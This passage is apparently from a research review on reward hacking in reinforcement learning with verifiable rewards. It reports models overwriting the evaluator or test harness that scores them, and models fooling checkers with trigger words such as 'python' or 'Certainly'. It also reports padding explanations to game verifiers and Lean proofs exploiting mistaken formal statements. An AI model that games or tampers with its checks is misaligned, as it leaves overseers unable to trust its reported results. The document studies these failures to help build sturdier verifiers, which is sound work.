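The numbers 3, 4 and 5 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 is slightly more than 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of the $d_i$, using each power of each $d_i$ at most once. For example, 14 is the sum of 9 and 1, which are powers of 3, and 4, which is a power of 4.

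The answer depends on whether 1 counts as a power. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, part of a library of conjectures written in Lean, now lists the two versions separately. Aristotle proved the easier version, which allows 1 because any number to the power of zero is 1. The harder version allows only higher powers.

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), another discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, judged the proof correct and about as difficult as a competition problem. Erdős had asked the easier question in two fairly obscure collections of problems from 1997. He and three colleagues had asked the harder one in the original 1996 paper, and the new proof does not appear to address it. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 and miswritten it, but noted that the 1996 paper never mentions the easy argument, which suggests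 that Erdős and his colleagues had overlooked it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues instead describe the case as a mistake in the formal version that nobody noticed until Aristotle exploited it. Bloom's account is more convincing because he traces the formal statement to something Erdős wrote, so any mistake may well have been Erdős's own.

Whether the proof counts as gaming depends on which version was the intended task. Even if it was the harder version, the proof is a weaker counterexample than the train example. A model that lists the eastbound trains could have given a rule instead, and the checker would have accepted it. Aristotle received only the easier statement, and that choice of statement left it no way to solve the harder problem and still satisfy the checker.

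The same prover, Aristotle, worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to produce a less disputed result, a proof about the divisibility of factorials. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains the proof and describes the problem as the first Erdős problem that an AI system is regarded as having resolved fully on its own. The final output was a Lean proof, which Sothanaphan translated into ordinary mathematics so that more people could read it. The kernel gave the same guarantee for both problems, so mathematicians had to read the statements and know their history to learn which proof mattered more.

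Successful proofs can also reveal errors in the statements they prove. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the mathematician Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to formalize solutions to about ten Erdős problems, and this work revealed missing assumptions in one problem and a condition on the wrong variable in another. A suspiciously short proof is often the first sign of a faulty statement.

In a benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organization, models must prove either a Lean conjecture or its negation, so they can still succeed when the conjecture is false. But a model could also earn credit by refuting a mistranslation. FormalMath's statement about the sets $M$ and $N$ would be easy to refute, since it is enough to show that 2 belongs to $M$ and not to $N$.

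### Looking for loopholes on purpose

Some mathematicians now use AI systems to look for flaws in their own formal proofs. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports a geometry result whose Lean proof at first assumed several published theorems. If one of these theorems were false or misstated in Lean, Lean's kernel would still accept everything that followed from it.

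The researchers therefore had an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examine the code for several hours. They asked it to prove a stronger result than they thought possible, or to find a counterexample to one of the published theorems. The agent couldn't prove the stronger result, but it found that two of the published sources contained wrong claims, though neither would have been easy to turn into a contradiction in Lean. The researchers then removed their reliance on the literature one source at a time by proving the sources in Lean.

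Here the verifier had real faults, and a very capable system was told to look for a way to exploit them, but it failed to prove anything it shouldn't have. A single attempt of a few hours is modest evidence, and a longer search might have succeeded. Still, it suggests that a fault in a verifier leads to gaming only if a search can find a way to use that fault to get a high score.

Gupta and Joshi describe an answer checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more, as it would if it ignored errors of up to one part in ten thousand. This fault is completely predictable, but it would be hard to exploit on its own, because a model has to get within one of the correct answer to benefit, which usually means doing nearly all the work of solving the problem.

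### Evaluation code that a model can change

Coding agents often work on the same computer as the tests that score them. An agent that can edit files may be able to rewrite the tests, and then it doesn't matter how accurate they were.

Gupta and Joshi review two studies that trained models under these conditions. In one, Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Its early attempts failed and became rarer, but later ones succeeded. By the end of training, 99.9% of its responses tampered with the evaluator, and it solved only 1.2% of the tasks. In the other study, models could overwrite a test harness, but only two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Where tampering became common, it peaked at 80% to 90% of responses.

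The harness in the second study was open to tampering in all eight cases, but reinforcement learning did not lead to tampering in six of them. A defender of the claim can fairly say that a verifier the model can rewrite is not a strong one, but that weakness was present in all eight cases, so it does not explain why their outcomes differed. Gupta and Joshi also cite a test of 13 leading finished models on software-tool tasks graded by scripts. The share of attempts in which a model exploited the grading ranged from zero to 22.3%, depending on the model.

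## Whether a checker that was gamed was ever strong

Every checker that the models gamed had a flaw. The checker for the trains task accepted lists in place of rules, a bug kept some proofs from reaching Lean's kernel, and some models could overwrite the tests used to grade them. A defender of the claim can reply that none of these checkers was strong, so they don't show that models can game a strong verifier. Whether this reply works depends on what "strong" means.

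### Four meanings of "strong"

A verifier is *sound* if it is rarely wrong about the property it computes. Lean's kernel and the program that compares the trains' labels are sound, but the judge that approved "Thought Process:" was not.

*Fidelity* is how closely the property matches what the designers want. The check on the trains' labels is sound but lacks fidelity.

*Isolation* means that the system being evaluated can't alter the verifier or keep it from running. Phi-4-mini's evaluator lacked isolation, and so did Lean's kernel while the `apply?` bug let some proofs bypass it.

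*Robustness under optimization* means that a system can train or search for high scores without getting wrong solutions past the verifier.

A verifier with perfect soundness, fidelity and isolation accepts only real successes, so no optimizer can game it. The defenders are certainly right about this, but it follows from the definition of gaming. Real verifiers all have some flaw, and the runs with the leaky MBPP tests and the unprotected test harness showed that having a flaw doesn't determine whether the optimizer will game the verifier. A flaw explains why gaming was possible, but plenty of verifiers that nobody has gamed also have flaws.

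### A claim that no result could refute

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) makes robustness part of the definition of a verifier. A verifier must be sound and take little compute to run, and even a generator trained to attack it must be unable to systematically earn rewards for false claims. Under this definition, a checker that models gamed was never a verifier.

A verifier that no optimizer can game is a sensible goal for engineers, but defining "strong" that way makes the claim empty, because "models never game strong verifiers" is then true by definition. A company with two code checkers couldn't use the definition to predict which one its next model will game. It would have to wait until training was over, and the definition would fit any outcome. Since no result could count against the claim, the successes of AI systems that write Lean proofs can't support it.

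In practice, people can only test robustness against particular attacks. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers retrained to reject the strings that had fooled it. During later training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the runs stopped collapsing. But the retrained judges were still vulnerable to a separate search, in which the researchers found new strings that the judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

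The defenders' reply becomes a real prediction if they measure strength before optimization begins and say in advance what counts as strong. Any such measurement needs a set of responses to try the verifier on. The false positive rate, for example, is

$$\delta_{FP}(D) = \Pr_{y \sim D}(\text{accept } y \mid y \text{ is wrong})$$

where $D$ is the distribution from which the responses $y$ come. Rad and colleagues could leave $D$ out because their model assumes that the verifier accepts every wrong response with the same probability. When errors are systematic, the rate depends on $D$, so someone has to choose it. The untrained model's responses are easy to collect, but training may produce very different ones.

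### Error rates measured before training

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how well early error rates predict the outcome. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. They planted errors in an exact checker, so they could still track the models' true accuracy throughout. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new problems. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% right and OLMo3-7B got 16.2%.

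| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

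Random errors did fairly little damage, as Rad and colleagues' model predicts. The checker that accepted "python" nearly eliminated the models' ability to do the task. Its false positive rate was very low at the start of training, so its J was close to 1. The checker that accepted half of all wrong answers had a J of 0.5. A developer who chose between the two by their early J would have picked the one that accepted "python".

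J can also underestimate how much a model will learn. Another checker rejected every right answer written in English. Nearly all responses were in English at first, so its J was close to 0, which predicts almost no learning. But Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then got better at arithmetic.

A third comparison counts against any measure of strength based on error rates. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one on either side, and a second accepted them within the same distance on only one side. The one-sided checker makes some of the two-sided checker's mistakes and no others, so its error rate can't be higher on any set of responses. Yet the models trained with it were less accurate, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it pushed the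 models to overestimate or underestimate. If a checker accepts errors only when they are too high, a model that often makes small errors gets more reward by aiming a little high, whereas with the two-sided checker it does best by aiming for the right answer.

This result challenges even the milder thesis that, all else equal, a stronger verifier makes gaming less likely. That thesis can hold only if "stronger" means something other than having a lower error rate.

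### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

The models did more than add the magic word to their usual answers. They mostly opened with "Certainly" and then did the arithmetic correctly, but with "python" they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$, which is the feature that makes the checker accept a response:

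$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage response $y_i$ would have under a perfect checker. Suppose a model writes four responses to a problem and two are right, so the right ones have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. Then $C$ is 1 if the trigger appears only in the two right responses, 0 if it appears in one right and one wrong response, and −1 if it appears only in the wrong ones.

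The other quantity is the trigger's *initial frequency*, the share of the untrained model's responses that contain it. Egashira and colleagues collected 10,240 responses from an untrained model and picked out about 60 phrases of three words that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained one model per phrase with a checker that accepted any response containing it. These are four of the phrases:

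| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Right after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model trained on it learned to repeat the prompt without giving an answer. "Let me verify" also tended to appear in wrong responses, but it was rarer, and right answers without it became dominant before it could spread, so the checker's flaw did almost no harm. The two phrases that tended to appear in right responses spread along with correct arithmetic, and progress stalled once nearly every response contained them.

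Gupta and Joshi write that the loss of accuracy in these results follows the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name both factors but don't give this formula, and the four examples don't fit it. If a negative product means harm, "let me verify" should be the second most harmful phrase, but it was the least harmful. If only the size of the product matters, "to the result" should be the most harmful, but "reason step by" did far more damage.

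Both quantities depend on the untrained model as well as the checker. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during its run, so the checker that had ruined the other two models trained it about as well as an exact checker did. But it collapsed under most of the checkers that accepted nearly right answers, although those checkers had only held the others back. This may be because it could already produce nearly right answers, so rewarding them taught it little.

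The triggers are artificial and the task is a single kind of arithmetic. Within that setting the results are fairly solid, since the same patterns appeared across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

### Accuracy tests and fuzzing

Learned verifiers with real flaws have also passed tests and then failed in training. According to Egashira and colleagues, *From accuracy to robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based checkers with language-model verifiers for mathematical answers. The language-model verifiers were more accurate on a fixed dataset but easier to game, and models trained with them ended up worse.

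Gupta and Joshi report that the verifier in the failed run was a fine-tuned *generative* one, which writes out its verdict, and that its reward diverged from true accuracy at around step 450. A *discriminative* verifier, which outputs only a score, did not fail in this way. Simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases. The accuracy figures were misleading, but a developer who had tried those patterns before training would have seen the danger.

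Attacking a verifier before training doesn't always reveal that it can be gamed. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier for individual steps of reasoning that had resisted attacks built from its own gradients. A model still gamed it during training, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the model's responses.

*Fuzzing*, which means running a program on many deliberately awkward inputs, is a more systematic way to look for holes. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to verifiers. Ray wrote faulty checkers for arithmetic answers, short programs and *tool calls* (the structured commands a model uses to operate other software), paired each with a stricter one, and looked for responses that only the faulty checker accepted. The faulty checkers accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the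 strict ones accepted none.

These percentages are weak evidence about real verifiers, because Ray planted the bugs and chose the responses. The method is more informative about individual holes. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false positive rate for arithmetic from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical comparison brought it to zero. In every trial, a simple search over a fixed set of response templates found a hole in the faulty arithmetic and tool-call checkers within four tries.

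Ray also tried three existing checkers, and the results show that a low error rate can be misleading. One, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it had failed to read any of them. Another, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong arithmetic responses, all of which contained the right number without marking it as the final answer. Whether these are errors depends on whether the task requires a marked answer, so Ray had to settle that question of fidelity before counting false positives.

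None of the training experiments used a language model. Fuzzing can therefore show that a hole exists and that a simple search can find it, but not whether a given model will.

### Spoiling an exact reward

Most studies can't measure how far a verifier departs from the truth, because they have nothing exact to compare it with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a task built on *gates*, which are lists of rules that decide whether to allow an AI agent's action. Each decision depends on up to ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. There are 124,416 combinations of features, few enough for a program to go through them all and find every minimal set of features that fixes a decision whatever the other features are.

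The language model has to explain a gate's decision in a few sentences. It earns a high exact reward if it cites the features that matter and leaves out the rest. Arunkumar and colleagues then spoiled this reward in seven ways and measured two properties of each spoiled verifier:

- *Selection error* is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half.
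- *Sign* is whether its scores are too high on average, which makes it optimistic, or too low, which makes it pessimistic.

They trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against each verifier and also scored every response with the exact reward, which did not affect the training. Training on the exact reward instead raised the score on new gates from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. The last column shows how far the other runs fell short of 0.871, with two numbers where there were two runs.

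| What the verifier does | Selection error | Sign | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.209 | Optimistic | 0.204, 0.232 |
| Checks that no needed feature is missing | 0.193 | Optimistic | 0.179 |
| Checks only that the decision is right | 0.453 | Optimistic | 0.158 |
| Misreads each feature's citation 15% of the time | 0.192 | Pessimistic | 0.193, 0.223 |
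| Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.090 | Pessimistic | 0.006 |
| Uses an outdated list of rules | 0.066 | Pessimistic | −0.003, 0.031 |
| Treats similar features as the same | 0.036 | Optimistic | 0.027, 0.065 |

Arunkumar and colleagues distinguish four patterns of training. In the first two rows of the table, the model gamed the verifier by padding its explanations with irrelevant features. Neither verifier could penalize this, since adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. In the first run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered.

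When the verifier checked only the decision, nearly every response stated the right one, so whole groups got the same reward and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Misreading the citations diluted the training signal and led to rambling explanations. The last three verifiers did little or no harm, because they mostly ranked explanations correctly even when their scores were inaccurate.

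The language-model judge is a good test of the method. Its scores were too high when training began (0.884 against a true 0.731), so the researchers informally expected the model to game it. The method predicted little harm because the judge's selection error was low, and that prediction was right, though in only one run.

### What sign adds, and what did not replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues combine these measurements in one formula:

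$$\text{shortfall} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps in which the responses to a prompt got different rewards. The fitted value of $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first run in the table, $u$ was 0.547, so the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 ≈ 0.21, close to the observed 0.204.

Under the formula, an optimistic verifier appears to do 2.3 times as much damage as a pessimistic one, but this holds only after accounting for $u$. The verifier that checked for missing features and the one that misread citations had almost the same selection error. The optimistic one did slightly less damage, but in half as many useful steps, which raises its $\beta$. The sign of a verifier's error is therefore a better guide to the kind of failure than to how much reward a run of fixed length will lose.

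The researchers fitted the formula after the first set of runs, so its close fit doesn't show that it can predict new results. They then repeated the experiments with different software and hardware and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, and wrote down their predictions in advance, as anyone defending the claim about verifier strength has to do to escape the charge of circularity. Nine of the predictions held, six failed, and one held only within the noise.

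The four patterns recurred. The verifier that encouraged padding lowered the true reward in all ten of its new runs, clearly in seven, but the shortfall was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with about 0.218 in the original runs. Differences in numerical precision and in the number of trainable parameters did not explain why it was smaller.

One change to the model had the predicted effect. More initial training on example explanations raised Phi's starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, and the shortfall grew from 0.017 to 0.087. The verifier was the same, but the more capable model was apparently better at exploiting it.

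Even an exact reward can become a less accurate measure when the task changes. The researchers also asked their models to explain decisions under real access rules from public software projects. The model that had learned to pad its citations got the highest combined score for precision and recall, 0.779, although the differences between models were within the margin of error. Citing nearly everything was an effective way to score well in these cases.

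### What the training record can't reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves three limits on watching for gaming during training as a substitute for these tests. The paper assumes that the training record includes every prompt, response and verdict, as well as the model's parameters, but nothing about correctness beyond the verdicts. It also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response.

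Two programmers might train identical models on the same twenty sorting tests. One wants a program that sorts any list, while the other needs only those twenty outputs, so a program that stores them is a good solution. The tests give the same verdicts for both, so the training records follow the same probability distribution. Any alarm for gaming that relies on these records will therefore go off equally often for both programmers, although storing the outputs is a problem only for the first.

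Knowing that gaming has occurred isn't enough to tell which accepted responses are wrong. For any accepted response and any method of labeling it right or wrong from the record, some standard of correctness fits all the verdicts but makes the method's label wrong at least half the time.

The third limit is that no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer gamed responses without also risking fewer right ones. A different standard can fit the same verdicts but swap which responses count as gamed and which count as right, so a correction that helps under one standard does harm under the other.

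These limits apply to guarantees. Anyone who sees a model answer every question with "Thought Process:" can tell that something has gone wrong, but only because they know what an answer should look like, which the verdicts don't show. Likewise, we can't determine a verifier's fidelity from its own scores alone, however many there are.

An experiment in the same paper shows how much outside information can help. A small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. The researchers first taught the model to give a mixture of right, gamed and rejected responses. After training with GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were right. When the researchers checked a random quarter of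 the accepted responses during training and used the results to correct each update, 95.2% were right.

Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, replacing the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. Doing so every tenth step mostly repaired the runs that had stalled, but they had to do it every second step to prevent the collapse with "python".

### Which measure predicts best

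Selection error seems to improve on J because it works for graded scores, but for a pass-or-fail verifier it is the same measure in another form. Take one right response and one wrong one, and suppose the verifier judges them independently. It prefers the wrong one with probability $\delta_{FP}\,\delta_{FN}$, and it gives both the same verdict if it accepts both or rejects both. Counting ties as half, the selection error is

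$$s = \delta_{FP}\,\delta_{FN} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\delta_{FP}(1-\delta_{FN}) + (1-\delta_{FP})\,\delta_{FN}\right] = \frac{1-J}{2}$$

Arunkumar and colleagues present their results as an answer to Egashira and colleagues' finding that error rates don't predict damage. But on the untrained models' responses, the "python" checker had a J close to 1 and so a selection error close to 0, which would wrongly suggest that the checker is harmless. Selection error also can't explain why the one-sided checker did more damage than the two-sided one. Selection error worked for the gates partly because the researchers had thought of the padding exploit before the model found it and had included padded explanations in their test set.

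Correlation has a similar weakness. Reddy and Karmakar studied verifiers that pick the best of many candidates. If true scores and the verifier's scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the verifier achieves a fraction $\rho$ of the gain that a perfect one would. Outside that idealized case, correlation predicted the gain poorly. A learned verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved 32% of the possible gain in one set of programming tasks, while a language-model judge with a correlation of only 0.12 achieved 74% in another. In a reanalysis of 21 problems, a rank-based version predicted the judge's results with a median error of about 4%. All of these correlations describe how a verifier scores one generator's candidates, and training would change those candidates.

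For graded rewards, selection error combined with sign has the best record so far, though that record covers only one kind of task and models of about four billion parameters. It is almost a property of the verifier alone, since researchers can measure it without running the model they intend to train. But the test set has to contain the tricks the model will find. The formula for damage also needs $u$, which requires a short trial run, and the size of the damage varied with the model.

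For pass-or-fail checkers, conditional advantage and initial frequency do better than J, and both depend on the model. The audit in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* likewise used 16 sampled programs per task to predict where weak tests would reward faulty programs. Gupta and Joshi similarly find from their 58 studies that an error's harm depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. They recommend measuring error rates on the model's own responses at the start and end of training. Their evidence comes mostly from one family of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a version of Qwen.

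A defender can call this combination of measurements "verifier strength". The definition is not circular, because developers can measure most of it in advance and some predictions based on it have been correct. But to apply it to the "python" checker, developers have to know how often the model writes "python" and how good its arithmetic is when it does. Those are facts about the model's tendencies before it is trained against the checker.

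## The case that the model's prior decides

The checker that accepted anything containing "python" ruined two models but barely harmed a third, which never wrote the word. This suggests that a model's *prior*, the probabilities it gives to each kind of solution before optimization begins, could explain the outcome instead of verifier strength. If optimization mainly makes a model do more of what it already does, then even under the same verifier, a model that tends to solve problems will get better at solving them, and one that tends to take shortcuts will end up gaming.

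One way to test this view is to remove all the information from the verifier and see whether training still improves the model.

### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open language model specialized for mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Models from other families gained little or nothing.

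A random reward has a J of 0, so Rad and colleagues' model predicts no trend. The reward was equally uninformative for every language model, so it can't explain why Qwen improved and others didn't. Researchers disagree about the cause.

Rulin Shao and colleagues suspected a detail of GRPO called *clipping*. The algorithm samples responses from one version of the model and then makes several updates with them. To keep the model from changing too much, clipping stops these updates from pushing a token (a word or part of a word) further once its probability has changed by a set proportion, such as 20%. Random rewards push tokens up as often as down, so without clipping the pushes should cancel out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how clipping can upset this balance. A token that starts with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability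 can reach, so clipping blocks only downward pushes and the token becomes more likely on balance. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, both within reach, so clipping can block pushes in either direction and doesn't give the token the same upward bias. Clipping would therefore reinforce whatever the model already writes with high probability.

Wu and colleagues argue that clipping strengthened Qwen's memory of the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% word for word and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

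Next they generated 5- or 10-step arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen. Rewards for accurate answers steadily improved the model, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Some of the improvement on MATH-500 may also have been due to format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse with the developer's official chat template, and training mostly restored the performance it already had without the template.

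In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations. They calculate a limit on the effect of clipping and conclude that it provides no useful learning signal, although it makes the model's output more predictable. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen and may have memorized the same problems, but memorization is a less likely explanation for Llama's gains. Chen and colleagues instead propose that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Wu and colleagues had already rejected a simpler version of this idea because a strong model should also improve on new problems, and Qwen did not.

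All these explanations attribute the gains to something the model had before RLVR, whether confident habits, memorized answers or mathematical ability. That supports the view that the prior matters, and it means a higher score after RLVR doesn't show that the model learned anything from the verifier. But if Wu and colleagues are right, Qwen mostly recalled old solutions, so its gain was not a discovery. It also couldn't have gamed the random rewards, because every response had the same expected reward. The experiments with random rewards are therefore better evidence about why accuracy rises than about what separates discovery from gaming.

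### Two snapshots of one model

Qwen and Llama differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which part of a prior matters. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two snapshots of a single model, OLMo-2, whose developers published many versions saved during training. The earlier snapshot came from the end of general pre-training. The later one was trained on another 5 billion tokens from a more selective mixture with more task-focused data.

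Each snapshot wrote responses to newly generated arithmetic problems, and Mao and colleagues gave the responses random rewards. They then trained both snapshots on both sets of responses, so the two snapshots received identical responses and rewards. Each row of the table summarizes 16 runs.

| Responses from | Snapshot trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
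| Earlier snapshot | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier snapshot | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later snapshot | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later snapshot | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later snapshot gained more from both sets. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this, because the coin had rewarded the same wrong answers for both learners.

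The averages overstate the evidence. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points of the roughly 72 gained by all 16 runs, so the other 15 averaged about 0.4 points, no more than the earlier snapshot did. The last two rows are better evidence, because a single run can't account for most of the 13.7-point average. But both snapshots in those rows roughly doubled their starting accuracy, so the difference between them is large in percentage points but not in proportion.

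Mao and colleagues also let the snapshots write their own responses during training. With random rewards, the later snapshot gained 26.8 points on average, and the earlier one gained 4.3. Further training of the base model did not make gains from random rewards dependable. Across twelve snapshots from the later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three snapshots gained more than 10 points.

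Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, one run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no run ever scored above 23%. The improvement can't have come from the rewards or from practice on real questions. Mao and colleagues suggest that the instruction brings out useful behavior that training can then reinforce by chance. They also allow that the model may only have learned a more reliable way of producing answers it could already find.

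Rewarding right answers tests the prior more directly, because the verifier then works as intended. Two snapshots that both started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. The verifier was the same for both, so the gap must come from some other difference between them that starting accuracy did not reveal.

### When gaming crowds out right answers

The OLMo-2 experiments concern how much a model improves. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* addresses gaming more directly. It gives a condition under which gamed responses become a larger share of the responses the verifier accepts.

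The paper sorts responses into correct, gamed and rejected, with probabilities $P_G$, $P_H$ and $P_N$. It assumes the verifier accepts every correct response, so the probability of acceptance is $P = P_G + P_H$. The *hacked share* is the fraction of accepted responses that are gamed, $h = P_H/P$.

Training moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises $P$ fastest, which is the gradient $\nabla P$. Let $u_G$, $u_H$ and $u_N$ be the gradients of $\log P_G$, $\log P_H$ and $\log P_N$, so that each points toward making one kind of response more likely. The hacked share rises whenever $\log(P_H/P_G)$ rises, and

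$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{P_H}{P_G} = (u_H-u_G)\cdot\nabla P$$

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, a rise in acceptance is also a fall in rejection. Using both facts, we can write the gradient as

$$\nabla P = P(1-P)\left[(u_G-u_N) + h\,(u_H-u_G)\right]$$

Substituting this into the first equation shows that the hacked share grows exactly when

$$\underbrace{(u_H-u_G)\cdot(u_G-u_N)}_{\text{leakage}} \;+\; \underbrace{h\,\lVert u_H-u_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}} \;>\; 0$$

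*Hack bias* is never negative, and it grows with the hacked share because gamed responses then supply more of the reward. *Leakage* can be positive or negative. It is positive when the changes that favor right responses over rejected ones also favor gamed responses over right ones. For instance, if a verifier checks only the last two digits of an answer, a model that learns to get those digits right may also learn to copy them from a hint. Negative leakage counteracts hack bias and can outweigh it.

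### A worked example

The condition is simple for a model with only three adjustable numbers, one for each kind of response. Suppose the model turns them into probabilities with a *softmax*, which makes each probability proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its number. Then $u_H-u_G = (-1, 1, 0)$ and $u_G-u_N = (1, 0, -1)$, with entries in the order right, gamed, rejected. The leakage is −1 and the hack bias is $2h$, so the hacked share grows if $h$ is more than one half.

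The verifier rewards correct and gamed responses equally, so whichever kind is more common gets more reinforcement. In Rad and colleagues' model, the most common correct method displaces the others in the same way.

The following numbers come from a new calculation, not from the paper. Two models train against verifiers that accept every right response and one in eight wrong ones, so J is 0.875 for both. The table shows each model before training and once the verifier accepts 98.5% of its responses.

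| | Right | Gamed | Rejected | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, before | 20% | 10% | 70% | 33% |
| First model, after | 91% | 8% | 1.5% | 8% |
| Second model, before | 10% | 11.25% | 78.75% | 53% |
| Second model, after | 33% | 66% | 1.5% | 67% |

We can find the final shares without simulating the training. We give the three kinds of response weights $a$, $b$ and $n$ that start equal to their probabilities and stay proportional to them. Gradient training in this model keeps both $1/a - 1/b$ and $abn$ constant. For the first model, these constants are 5 − 10 = −5 and 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.014. The only weights that fit both constants and 98.5% acceptance are about 2.15, 0.183 and 0.036. The hacked share is therefore 0.183/(2.15 + 0.183), or about 8%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, changes the speed of training but not the path the weights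 take.

The two models gamed the verifier about equally often at the start. They ended up so far apart because the second model was correct half as often as the first, so gamed responses outnumbered correct ones among those the verifier accepted. A model can therefore end up gaming because it often fails at the task, even if it initially games no more than other models do. This fits the earlier kernel-writing experiment, in which the model that often copied the reference code could rarely write a correct kernel.

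A model can game its verifier and still be more accurate than it was before training. The second model answers correctly about three times as often after training as before. But its accuracy peaks at about 37%, when the verifier accepts around 92% of its responses, and then declines while the reward keeps rising.

The threshold of one half applies only to this simple model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports simulations with a richer model, in which gaming's share of the accepted responses grew even from a start of 30%. Accuracy rose and then fell in that case. It fell throughout when gaming began at 50%, and it rose throughout when gaming began at 10%. In the paper's language-model experiment, the starting model was trained on equal numbers of right and gamed responses, yet almost everything the verifier accepted at the end was gamed. In the softmax example, an even split would have stayed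 even. Leakage probably favored gaming in the language-model experiment, since copying the hint worked on every prompt.

The calculation supports the claim that the model's prior, rather than J, decides the outcome, but it doesn't show that verifier strength is irrelevant. If a verifier never accepts a wrong response, the hacked share is zero whatever the prior is. The prior can change the outcome only among responses that the verifier accepts.

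### A few examples of cheating

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models could overwrite a test harness, but only two of eight learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The experiment also provides the best evidence that a small change in a model's prior can turn discovery into gaming.

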